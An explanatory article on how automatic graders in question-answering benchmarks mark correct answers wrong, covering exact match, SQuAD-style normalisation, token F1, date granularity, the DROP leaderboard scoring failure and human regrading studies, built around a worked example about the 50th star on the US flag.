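# How question-answering evaluations mark correct answers wrong: exact match, date precision and hedged answers

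## How an automatic grader compares an answer with a reference

A question-answering evaluation tests how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions. Its makers collect questions, usually short factual ones, and store an answer to each. They ask the model the questions, grade its responses and report the share it got right. Developers use these scores to compare models, and researchers use them to measure how often a model makes false statements.

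A test can hold thousands of questions, so a program usually does the grading. It usually compares the model's answer with a stored one, called the reference answer or gold answer, instead of checking the facts. It marks the model's answer correct if the two agree and incorrect if they don't. This takes little work and is repeatable, but the program may mark a correct answer wrong if the model uses words the test's makers did not foresee, gives a year where they stored a full date, or puts "I think" in front of the answer.

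### From question to score

*Standard Scorers*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, gives a simple example. The question is "What is the capital of France?", the reference answer is "Paris", and the grader checks whether the model's response ends with "Paris".

Dates are harder to compare. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) discusses the question "When was the 50th star added to the United States flag?" A reference answer of "July 4, 1960" would be correct. Hawaii joined the Union on August 21, 1959, and President Eisenhower ordered the 50-star design the same day, but under federal law a new state's star takes effect only on the next fourth of July. *Executive Order 10834* (1959, on the Office of the Federal Register's site) kept the 49-star flag official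 until then. According to the Eisenhower Library, the new flag was first officially raised on July 4, 1960, at Fort McHenry.

Now suppose a model responds: "The flag gained its 50th star on July 4, 1960, after Hawaii became a state in August 1959." Before this can be compared with the reference, a program has to extract the answer from it. Extraction is easiest when the prompt has told the model where to put the answer. Inspect has an extractor for prompts that ask for a closing line beginning "ANSWER:", and *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) takes whatever follows "Answer:" on one set of factual questions. In mathematics, models conventionally mark the final result with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) takes the last box in the response, because a model may revise its answer partway through.

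Without such a marker, the extractor may pick out the wrong part of the response. If it took the last date in the response about Hawaii, it would return "August 1959". The comparison would rightly reject that date, even though the model had answered the question correctly. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore distinguishes failures to extract an answer from failures to match it to the reference.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses *q* for the question, *A* for the set of reference answers and *â* for the model's answer. The strictest common rule, exact match, marks *â* correct only if it is the same string as some member of *A*, usually after light clean-up such as lower-casing. Inspect can also search for the reference anywhere in the response, score the words that the two strings share, or use a model grader, a second language model that decides whether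 the response agrees with the reference. The sentence about Hawaii fails exact match. It also fails the check from the Paris example, because it ends in "1959", but it passes the search for the reference anywhere in the text, so the result depends on the rule even though the model's knowledge is the same.

Each verdict then becomes 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the score is the average over the questions. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a response without the required answer line as incorrect. A refusal can be labelled separately as "NOANSWER", but by default that also scores 0. If the scoring code crashes or a model grader returns a verdict that the software cannot read, Inspect leaves the question out of the average, because the grading failed, not the model being tested. So a run with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash in the scoring code and one unreadable verdict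 scores 1/2, not 1/4.

### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. A false pass is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct.

| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | Right verdict: exact match accepts "July 4, 1960" | False failure: exact match rejects "4 July 1960" |
| **The answer is wrong** | False pass: a search for the reference anywhere in the text accepts "Not July 4, 1960, but August 21, 1959" | Right verdict: exact match rejects "August 21, 1959" |

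The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which outcome counts as positive. In most question-answering research, a false positive is a bad answer accepted. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), which concerns graders that check work against a list of criteria, treats an unmet criterion as the positive class, so a false positive there is good work rejected. Describing the errors as "good answer rejected" and "bad answer accepted" avoids this ambiguity.

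The final score doesn't show how many false passes and false failures went into it. On a test of *N* questions, the reported score equals the true share of correct answers plus (false passes − false failures) / *N*. If a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly, 18 false failures and 4 false passes lower its score from 60% to 53% (106 out of 200). With 18 of each, the errors cancel and the score is exactly 60%, even though 36 of the verdicts are wrong.

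All of this depends on someone knowing which answers are correct. In practice, a person reads the question and the response, looks things up if necessary, and decides, which is not always easy.

### Five responses to the flag question

| Response | Would a person accept it? | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "1960" | Usually | Whether "when" calls for a day |
| "4 July 1960" | Yes | Nothing |
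| "The flag gained its 50th star on July 4, 1960, after Hawaii became a state in August 1959." | Yes | Whether the additional claims have to be true as well |
| "I think 1960, but I'm not sure" | Many would | Whether a year is enough, and whether doubt should cost anything |
| "I don't know the exact date. Please check an official source." | No | Whether it deserves the same zero as a wrong date |

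"4 July 1960" differs from the reference only in the order of its parts. (Written as "4/7/1960" it would be a different matter, since an American reader would take that for April 7.)

Researchers disagree about whether "1960" is correct. Kamalloo and colleagues treat it as a valid answer to this very question. *Judging the Judges* (2024) includes guidelines for model graders under which an underspecified answer is incorrect, such as "December" when the reference is "December 20". The guidelines accept additional detail and needless wordiness, provided the additional information is not itself incorrect, so the sentence about Hawaii passes. Had the model written "after Alaska became a state", the date would still be right, but the added detail would be wrong because Alaska's was the 49th star. A grader that followed the guidelines strictly would reject that answer, though a teacher might accept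 it.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, which has three grades. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the reference in full nor contradicts it. If the reference is "July 4, 1960", then on a literal reading of these definitions, "I think 1960, but I'm not sure" would be graded "not attempted" because the month and day are missing. A confident "1960" would get the same grade, so the hedge makes no difference here.

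The refusal is not a correct answer, but a user who would rather get no answer than a false one has reason to prefer it to "August 21, 1959". A score that gives both responses a zero cannot reflect that preference.

### Wording, granularity and hedging

Answers that a person would accept differ from the reference in three ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The simplest mismatch is in wording or format. "4 July 1960" and the sentence about Hawaii both contain everything in the reference, arranged differently. Names vary in the same way, as in Kamalloo and colleagues' example of "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar". A sample error report in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) adds answers in another language and answers with words where the reference has digits. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) sets up an artificial checker that gives zero to correct answers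 in one particular format, to represent rule-based checkers that fail on valid but unexpected notation. The content of these answers is not in dispute, so in principle a better program could grade them all correctly.

Granularity is how precise an answer is: a day, a year, a decade. If the reference is "July 4, 1960", the answer "1960" is true but less precise, and cleaning up the text won't make the two match. Someone has to decide whether the less precise answer is enough. An answer can also be more precise than the reference. If the reference were "1960", the answer "July 4, 1960" would add detail, and "July 5, 1960" would have the right year and a wrong day. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) treats a date as a value with several parts, and under its grading instructions a false part is worse than a missing one. Places also have levels of precision. Kamalloo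 and colleagues accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the site of a football game. The boundaries between their categories are blurred, though. They classify "1524" against "the 16th century" as symbolic equivalence, alongside rounded numbers, where one might expect granularity.

A hedged answer expresses doubt, gives an approximation or names several candidates. Grading it depends on how far it commits to one answer. If the reference is "1960", a search for that string would accept "1959 or 1960", even though the response doesn't settle on a year. "Around 1960" does settle on one, though loosely. A grader that checks only whether certain characters are present can't distinguish a year given as the answer from one merely mentioned, so it can wrongly accept hedged answers as readily as it wrongly rejects them.

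### When the reference is wrong

Sometimes the comparison works as intended but the reference answer is wrong. One question in the data that Kamalloo and colleagues examined asks for the largest ethnic group in Mexico. The reference was "K'iche'", but they say the correct answer is "Mestizos". The only fix is to correct the data, because a grader loose enough to match "Mestizos" with "K'iche'" would accept nearly any answer.

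A milder fault is a reference list that is correct but incomplete. A model asked for a former name of Beijing may answer "Jicheng" when the list has only "Peking". Both are correct, but they are different names from different periods, so the mismatch is not a spelling difference either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the answer checkers that developers use in training, also discusses wrong and incomplete references separately from checkers that fail on format or notation.

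Evaluators have to decide whether to grade answers against the facts or against the reference. Wang and colleagues removed questions whose stored answers were evidently incorrect, but they kept some references with factual errors and based their judgements on them. Under that rule, a grader is correct to fail a true answer that contradicts a faulty reference, although the same verdict is a false failure when judged against the facts.

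### Why string comparison once fitted the task

Comparing strings made sense for the first question-answering systems. Kamalloo and colleagues trace the standard procedure to reading-comprehension tests. In these tests, the system typically copied its answer from a passage, and the reference was a stretch of words that a person had marked in the same passage. If the passage gave a date as "July 4, 1960", the reference and a correct answer would both give it in that form. The system could pick the wrong stretch or include an extra word, but it had little opportunity to rephrase.

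Contest rules also encouraged bare answers. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* describes the 2002 round of a contest at TREC, a series of text-retrieval evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Systems had to return "nothing more or less than an answer" rather than a snippet of text. When an output contains only the answer, a grader doesn't have to extract it from surrounding prose, which removes a source of error.

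A conversational model composes its response, so it may repeat the question, explain the background, add a caveat or write the date in a form that no source document used. Wang and colleagues considered exact match inapplicable to such long responses and instead checked whether any reference answer appears somewhere in the text. This check accepts the sentence about Hawaii but still rejects "4 July 1960" and "1960", because neither contains the reference string. It also introduces a new error, accepting the vague response "in the 1960s" when the reference is "1960" because the response contains those four digits.

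### What the question asks and what the test is for

No rule for comparing strings can determine whether "1960" is correct, because that depends on the question's wording and the purpose of the test. "1960" is a complete answer to "In what year…?" but not to "On what date…?" "When…?" could mean either, so Wei and colleagues had the writers of SimpleQA use "what year" or "what date" instead. *The Myth of the Obvious Answer*, an older TREC slide on how people judged answers in its contests, lists the granularity of dates among the points on which opinions legitimately differ.

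Whether a grader should reject an answer for its format depends just as much on what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. They advise test-makers to measure only the phenomenon and to check how format requirements affect the results. A grader that rejects "4 July 1960" for its format is therefore wrong if the flag question is meant to test knowledge of history, but right if it is meant to test instruction following and the prompt prescribed a different date format.

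By law, each new star on the US flag takes effect on a fourth of July, so only the year varies. Someone who answers "1960" for Hawaii's star has avoided the likely mistake of giving 1959, the year Hawaii joined. Accepting "1960" would do little harm in a history test, but it would do much more in a test of software that fills in the date field of a museum catalogue, because that field needs a day. The reference answer "July 4, 1960" doesn't show whether the test-maker meant to require the day or simply copied the fullest date available.

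## Exact match, normalisation and word overlap

Much of the automatic grading of short answers goes back to a short scoring script that Rajpurkar and colleagues released with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). The dataset is a reading-comprehension test of more than 100,000 questions. The script reports exact match, which is all or nothing, and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Both are still widely used. In *PEDANTS* (2024), Li, Mondal and colleagues examined fourteen papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models, and found that twelve graded with exact match or F1.

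### The SQuAD script, line by line

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, publishes a copy of the official script. It puts the model's answer and every reference answer through the same clean-up, or normalisation, in this order:

1. Change all letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation, including commas, full stops, hyphens and apostrophes. Nothing takes its place, not even a space.
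3. Replace "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as whole words.
4. Reduce every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space, and trim the ends.

"July 4, 1960" becomes "july 4 1960". Write *n*(*x*) for the cleaned-up form of a string *x*, and keep *â* for the model's answer and *A* for the set of reference answers. Exact match is then

EM(*â*, *A*) = 1 if *n*(*â*) = *n*(*a*) for at least one *a* in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

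For token F1, the script splits each cleaned-up string at the spaces into words, or tokens, and ignores their order. Let *c* be the number of words that the answer shares with one reference *a*. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Precision is the fraction of the answer's words that are shared, recall is the fraction of the reference's words that are shared, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

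*P* = *c* / |*â*|, *R* = *c* / |*a*|, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 2*c* / (|*â*| + |*a*|)

Here |*â*| and |*a*| are the numbers of words in the two strings. If the strings share no words, F1 is 0. When a question has several references, the script computes each score against all of them and keeps the highest. It then averages over the questions, counting unanswered ones as 0.

Partial credit made sense for SQuAD because people copied the answers out of a passage, and when two copied answers partly overlap, they are usually the same answer cut differently. Each question in the development and test sets had at least three human answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by grading the second answer against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, not from disagreement about the answer. For example,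 one person might mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair scores 0 on exact match but 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67 on F1, because once "the" is removed, the phrases have two and four words and share two.

### What the two scores do to a date

Dates have no inessential words of that kind. The table shows the grades for ten responses to the question about the flag's 50th star, with "July 4, 1960" as the only reference answer.

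| Response | After clean-up | Exact match | Token F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "July 4, 1960" | july 4 1960 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "4 July 1960" | 4 july 1960 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| "July 4th, 1960" | july 4th 1960 | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| "The flag gained its 50th star on July 4, 1960, after Hawaii became a state in August 1959." | 16 words, 3 of them shared | 0 | 0.32 | Yes |
| "1960-07-04" | 19600704 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
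| "1960" | 1960 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes, if a year is enough |
| "Not July 4, 1960" | not july 4 1960 | 0 | 0.86 | No |
| "July 5, 1960" | july 5 1960 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| "July 4, 1959" | july 4 1959 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| "August 21, 1959" | august 21 1959 | 0 | 0 | No |

Exact match rejects every wrong answer here, but it accepts only one of the correct ones. F1 gives "4 July 1960" full marks because it ignores word order. But it also scores the wrong date "July 5, 1960" higher than the correct year, and a denial of the right date higher still. The date in international standard format, "1960-07-04", is as precise as the reference but scores zero, because normalisation deletes its hyphens, turning it into one eight-digit word.

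An evaluator could set a pass mark for F1 to decide which answers count as correct, but no pass mark can separate the correct "July 4th, 1960" from the wrong "July 5, 1960", because both score 0.67. A pass mark of 0.9 would accept "4 July 1960" and reject every wrong answer in the table, but it would also reject most of the correct ones.

F1 counts matching words but ignores how the other words change the answer's meaning. It can therefore score "July 5, 1960", which is wrong, above "1960", which leaves out the month and day but is true. For a reference of *k* different words, an answer of the same length with one wrong word scores (*k* − 1)/*k*, while an answer that gives just one of the words scores 2/(*k* + 1). With the two-word reference "July 1960", the year alone correctly scores higher than "August 1960", at 0.67 against 0.50. With three or more words, the wrong date scores higher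 than the year alone. The gap widens as the reference gets more detailed. If the test-maker had stored "Monday, July 4, 1960", an answer with the wrong day would get 0.75 and the correct year 0.40.

Because F1 ignores word order, it can also give a wrong answer a perfect score. The response "Brazil 7, Germany 1" has an F1 of 1 against the reference "Germany 7, Brazil 1".

In a similar example from Li and colleagues, "Joseph Biden" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "Joe Biden", and "2021" has the same score against "Jan 20, 2021". They count the name as correct and the year as incorrect, because their rules require exact dates unless the question asks for an approximation. The date rule is disputable (Kamalloo and colleagues would presumably accept "2021", as they accept "1960"), but if both verdicts are right, no single F1 pass mark can produce them. Li and colleagues therefore trained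 a classifier that also uses the question type and the applicable grading rule.

### Errors that the clean-up introduces

Normalisation is meant to remove differences that shouldn't matter, but it sometimes misses or creates them, and it sometimes removes differences that do matter.

Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of "s-block" and "s block", two spellings of the same part of the periodic table. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation, which turns the first into "sblock" and leaves the second as two words, so exact match and F1 are both 0. Replacing punctuation with a space turns both spellings into "s block". A grading script on Hugging Face, adapted from the dialogue-research software ParlAI, does this, and so does the normaliser for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in a code file on GitVerse. But this method also turns "U.S." into "u s", which no longer matches "US", and "1,000"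 into "1 000", which no longer matches "1000". Deleting the punctuation preserves both matches. Two teams can therefore report different "exact match" scores for identical responses because their scripts treat punctuation differently.

Deleting punctuation causes the most problems for numbers. The SQuAD script turns both "3.97" and "39.7" into "397", so it accepts an answer that is ten times too large. It also deletes minus signs, so "-5" matches "5". Equal numbers can fail to match, because "12.5" becomes "125" and "12.50" becomes "1250".

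The clean-up also doesn't convert number words into digits. *Quasar* (2017) used the same kind of clean-up, and its human testers lost marks for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". The paper calls the metrics "far from perfect" for free-form answers, but suggests that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. That is plausible if every system makes such mismatches equally often, but less so if one writes digits and another writes words.

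Removing articles also deletes "A" when it is a name. "Hepatitis A" becomes "hepatitis", so the script accepts "hepatitis" alone. If the reference is the blood group "A", clean-up leaves it empty, and exact match accepts an empty response. F1 gives even the response "A" a score of 0, because there are no words left to match.

The script's punctuation list covers only plain keyboard characters. It strips the straight apostrophes from "K'iche'" but not curly ones, so the same name fails to match if the model writes it with curly apostrophes. The TriviaQA version adds curly apostrophes to its list.

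Most of these cases are rare in an ordinary trivia test. They become common when most of the answers are numbers.

### How the scoring of DROP failed in 2023

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) requires a model to find facts in a passage and then count, sort or calculate with them. In late 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It ran the test with lm-evaluation-harness, evaluation software from the research group EleutherAI. The software closely followed DROP's official scoring code.

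The DROP results looked wrong. Hugging Face's article *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that the overwhelming majority of models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. Models that did well on the leaderboard's four older tests should have done well on DROP too, but only a few did. A user commenting on Hugging Face's *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023) had noticed that the model Mistral 7B answered the first question correctly with "10", kept writing, and got no credit.

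The first fault was in the clean-up of numbers. DROP's script has a step that SQuAD's lacks, which rewrites every number in a standard decimal form, presumably so that "10" and "10.0" will match. In Hugging Face's example the reference is "10". The model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then the beginning of an invented passage: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The script handled this as follows:

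1. It split the output at spaces and hyphens, but not at line breaks. The "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" therefore stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed the colon from that piece.
3. It rewrote each piece that it could read as a number. The reference "10" became "10.0". The piece that began with "10" also contained the word "Passage", so the script left it alone.
4. Later steps tidied the line breaks and separated the words. The model's answer now contained "10" and the reference was "10.0".

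The model's output and the reference answer had no word in common, so F1 was 0. Any numerical answer followed directly by a line break also scored 0. SQuAD's cruder normalisation would have matched the "10" in both, giving an F1 of 2/9, or 0.22. That is still a low score for a correct answer, but the step meant to help numbers match reduced it to 0.

The second fault was in how the software ended the model's response. Evaluation software cuts a model off when it produces a chosen stop sequence, which for DROP was the full stop. A model that began to write "12.25" was cut off at "12", and no model correctly answered a question whose answer was a decimal. The full stop also penalised the better models. These models imitated the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, so after giving the answer they started a new line and began making up the next question. The software let them continue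 until the first full stop, so a correct short answer was followed by extra words, which lowered its F1.

Hugging Face investigated with the team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring evaluation results, and examined five models in detail. To test the explanation, it cut the stored responses at the first line break and recomputed the scores. The new scores correlated well with the models' results on the other tests. They were only approximate, because decimals that the software had already cut off couldn't be restored.

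Hugging Face concluded that these faults would force it to re-run more than 50% of the examples. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal number and the model's output matched it up to the decimal point, so the full answer would probably have been correct. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the software might have cut short. These two groups make up 46% of all outputs, and the number clean-up had spoiled other answers as well. The figure of more than 50% is the share of verdicts that were unreliable, not the rate of false failures, because many of the re-run answers could still have been wrong.

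A re-run would have taken a lot of computing time, since the whole leaderboard update had used eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. It would also have repeated the clean-up fault, because the harness had faithfully reproduced the official code. Hugging Face decided to remove DROP from the leaderboard until someone developed a new version of the scoring. The flawed code had been public for a couple of years by then.

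The same leaderboard had a similar problem with GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where one of the stop sequences was a colon. A user on Hugging Face posted a response in which the model, working out an average typing speed, wrote that it would "add the three speeds and divide by 3:", then gave the sum and the correct result, 52. The software cut the response at the colon, so the grader never received the 52. Hugging Face acknowledged in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* that this stop sequence had unfairly lowered the scores of many verbose models.

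### What current tools do by default

Some current software still uses SQuAD's clean-up. PyTerrier, a toolkit for search and question-answering experiments, contains the same four steps in the same order, and NVIDIA's *Scoring* lists an exact-match function that compares normalised strings. General-purpose tools have diverged, and several are stricter than SQuAD was.

The lm-evaluation-harness documentation is unclear about whether there is a default metric for tasks in which a model writes its own answer. According to *Your First Task*, the software applies exact match automatically, but according to *Scoring & Metrics*, there is no default and the user must choose a metric. The built-in "f1" metric can't be used to score word overlap in these answers, because it works only on multiple-choice questions.

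In the source code of lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, exact match can compare a response with several references, using a comparison function from Hugging Face. That function normalises text only if the user turns the options on, so a difference in capitals or a final full stop makes the match fail. Its documentation gives an example with four pairs of strings, including "the cat" against "cat?" and "agent007" against "agent", which scores 0.25 with the default settings and 1.0 with all the options on.

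One of those options deletes every digit from both strings. "July 4, 1960" and "July 5, 1959" then both become "July ," and match. (The documentation describes this option, apparently by a copying mistake, as one that removes punctuation.)

Inspect lets the user choose the scorer. The end-of-response check from the Paris example is its `match` function, which ignores capitalisation by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. Separate functions score by token F1 or by exact match after normalisation. A numeric mode strips currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing. It keeps the percent sign because "60%" could mean either 60 or 0.6, so a test-maker who wants to accept "60%" for 60 has to list both forms.

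OpenAI's *Graders* describes a string check with a case-sensitive equality test and two tests for whether the response contains the reference. These graders are being phased out. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules the company's evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool. The equality test in Promptfoo's *Deterministic metrics* is just as literal. By default, it treats "é" encoded as one character as different from "é" encoded as "e" plus an accent, although the two look identical on screen.

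The table shows how these checks treat three correct responses when the reference is "July 4, 1960" and the user changes no settings.

| Check | "july 4, 1960" | "The answer is July 4, 1960" | "4 July 1960" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD script, exact match | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| lm-evaluation-harness, `exact_match` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Inspect, `match` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
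| OpenAI, `eq` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Promptfoo, `equals` | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

None of them accepts the day and month in the other order, which would take a program that can read dates.

Some of the tools also offer looser comparisons, which have the same weakness as token F1. Promptfoo can accept a response if its Levenshtein distance from the reference, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, is below a threshold. If the reference is "July 4, 1960", the wrong date "July 5, 1960" is one change away, "4 July 1960" is five away and "1960" is eight away, so any threshold that accepts either of the last two also accepts the wrong date. Promptfoo's more thorough character clean-up can also remove meaningful distinctions. It can make non-breaking spaces match ordinary ones, but it also turns "x²" into "x2", and Promptfoo advises using it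 only where such distinctions shouldn't affect the result.

Inspect's `cascade` function can combine a strict comparison with a more flexible one. It runs the grader that needs the least compute first and moves on to the next, for example a model grader, only if the first has not marked the answer correct. Any answer the strict comparison rejects is therefore graded again, so the strict comparison cannot cause a false failure by itself. Answers it accepts are not rechecked, however, and UK AISI warns that the method relies on the earlier graders never passing a wrong answer. With SQuAD's clean-up in the first stage, "39.7" would be marked correct when the right answer is "3.97", and the model grader would never run.

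## How often people overturn an exact-match failure

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams had people regrade answers that exact match had rejected, all from systems that are now old. The graders overturned from 8% to 76% of the rejections, depending largely on how the system phrased its answers and how lenient the graders were.

### Grading 301 questions again

In the main study, Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short reference answers from Wikipedia. They put these questions to twelve systems. Ten searched Wikipedia for relevant passages and produced a short answer from them. The other two were InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that answered without searching, prompted in two ways. The "zero-shot" prompt had no worked examples, while the "few-shot" prompt had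 64 questions with their reference answers, which showed the model what form an answer should take.

The twelve systems gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two annotators judged each one correct or incorrect, using a search engine if they wanted. They saw only the question and the answer, not which system had written it or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third annotator settled those. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the reference list and recalculated the scores.

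| System | Exact match | After re-grading | Share of rejections overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 71.4% | 67% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 75.8% | 63% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 43% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 39% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Exact match rejected 87.4% of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and people accepted 58.8 percentage points of that 87.4%, so they overturned 67% of the rejections (58.8/87.4). Across all twelve systems, scores were on average 24 percentage points higher when people judged the answers.

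In the two InstructGPT rows, the worked examples raised the exact-match score from 12.6% to 33.9%, but accuracy as judged by people rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%. Most of the exact-match gain came from the model writing answers that more closely resembled the references.

The share of correct answers that exact match accepts is a better measure of the grader than the share of its rejections that people overturn, which also depends on how many answers were wrong. Zero-shot InstructGPT answered about 215 questions correctly, and exact match accepted 38 of those answers, or 18%. For DPR, which copies its answers out of a passage, exact match accepted 78% of the correct answers.

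### The same pattern in other studies

Adlakha and colleagues found a similarly low acceptance rate in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). They gave four language models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) questions from three datasets, along with retrieved passages that included one containing the answer. Four hired graduate students graded 1,200 responses, two to each response, with a third judgement where the two disagreed. They judged 961 responses correct and 239 incorrect. Exact match accepted only 22% of the correct responses and one of the incorrect ones.

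Roughly three quarters of exact match's rejections in that sample were false failures. The near absence of false passes is weak evidence that exact match grades well, because it rejects almost any full sentence, right or wrong, and a grader that rejected everything would have no false passes.

The 22% is an average over models that answer in very different styles. On the full set of Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 1.4% on exact match and Flan-T5 scored 41.2%. Flan-T5's training data included Natural Questions, with thousands of reference answers in the expected style.

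Systems that were built to give short answers lost less. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, re-graded the entries in a contest for question-answering systems that had to fit within limits on storage. Three annotators rated each answer as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. Counting only the answers that at least two of them called definitely correct, the score of Microsoft's UnitedQA rose from 54.0% to 65.8%, and that of the smallest system from 26.8% to 32.5%. On balance, people overturned about 26% of the rejections in the first case and 8% in the second. (The paper gives UnitedQA's improvement as 21.9%, but that is relative to its original score. In percentage points it is 11.8.)

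A more lenient string comparison helps, but still leaves many false failures. Wang and colleagues graded the answers of five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. For the four language-model systems, they searched each answer for the reference string, and for the fifth they used exact match. GPT-4, used through ChatGPT, scored 61.8% on Natural Questions by this search and 78.8% when people graded its answers. Over all five systems on that dataset, the string comparisons rejected about 20% of the correct answers, and about 35% of their rejections were mistaken. Only 1.1% of all verdicts accepted a wrong answer.

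### Why exact match rejected the answers

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 distinct answers that exact match had rejected and people had accepted.

| Cause | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "ordinary citizens" for "citizens" |
| Question with many possible answers, not all of them listed | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
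| Different granularity | 15.0% | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or incorrect reference | About 14% | Two different dates for the "next episode" of a television series |

These shares already add up to nearly 100%, so a further category, for numbers that are equal or approximately equal, must be tiny or overlap with another one.

Within the first group, the most common mismatch was a few added or missing words, which caused 11.4% of all the false failures. Another 10.1% were explanatory responses that contained the reference answer word for word, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" when the reference was "1995". Different forms of a name caused 9.3%.

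Better matching of wording would fix only about half of the false failures. Another third come from unclear questions or from incomplete or incorrect reference answers.

The breakdown counts each distinct answer once, even if several systems gave it, so it is not an average over the twelve systems. Exact match wrongly rejected zero-shot InstructGPT's answers so often that this system alone accounts for about 177 of the 493, and its style strongly affects the percentages.

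Adlakha and colleagues tested models that wrote longer responses, and found a different breakdown. Of 448 responses that people accepted but that had a token F1 of 0.3 or less, 60.8% were more elaborate than the reference, and the next largest category, open-ended questions, made up 10.8%. The cut-off over-represents long responses, because an answer that differs from the reference by one word usually scores above 0.3 and is excluded.

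Min and colleagues examined 50 questions from the older contest on which people had called a rejected answer definitely correct. Granularity was a cause in 14% of them, close to the 15.0% that Kamalloo and colleagues found. Examples include "1982" against "October 1982" and the city of Pawtucket against the state of Rhode Island. Fifty questions is a small sample, so the closeness of the two figures is partly luck, but both studies suggest that granularity is a cause in a substantial minority of wrongly rejected answers to questions that people ask a search engine.

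### Automatic graders on the same answers

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested whether three automatic graders could replace human graders. One was BEM, a classifier trained to predict whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The others were InstructGPT and GPT-4.

| Grader | False failures left, all twelve systems | Wrong answers from zero-shot InstructGPT accepted | Score given to zero-shot InstructGPT |
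|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 493 | Not reported | 12.6% |
| BEM | 217 | 18 | 63.5% |
| InstructGPT | 149 | 30 | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 | 137 | 9 | 68.8% |
| People | – | – | 71.4% |

All three methods removed more than half of the false failures. They did best on differences of wording, numbers and granularity. They did worse on questions with many possible answers, which had caused 20.6% of the original 493 false failures. The two language models still failed on more than 10% of the 493 for that reason. All three methods were hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and incorrect references.

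The model graders also made a new kind of error, which was to accept wrong answers. People had judged 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers incorrect, and 47 of those contained claims that the evidence didn't support, often in a long and confident statement. As graders, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these wrong answers and GPT-4 accepted 9. The two look almost equally good if you count only false failures (149 and 137), so a test of a grader has to include wrong answers as well.

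The scores in the last column don't reflect all of these errors, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out. InstructGPT accepted about 232 of the 301 answers. If 30 of those were wrong, 202 were right, so it also rejected about 13 of the 215 answers that people had accepted. It therefore made at least 43 mistakes, although its score was only 5.7 points too high. GPT-4 made about 26 mistakes, and its score was 2.6 points too low.

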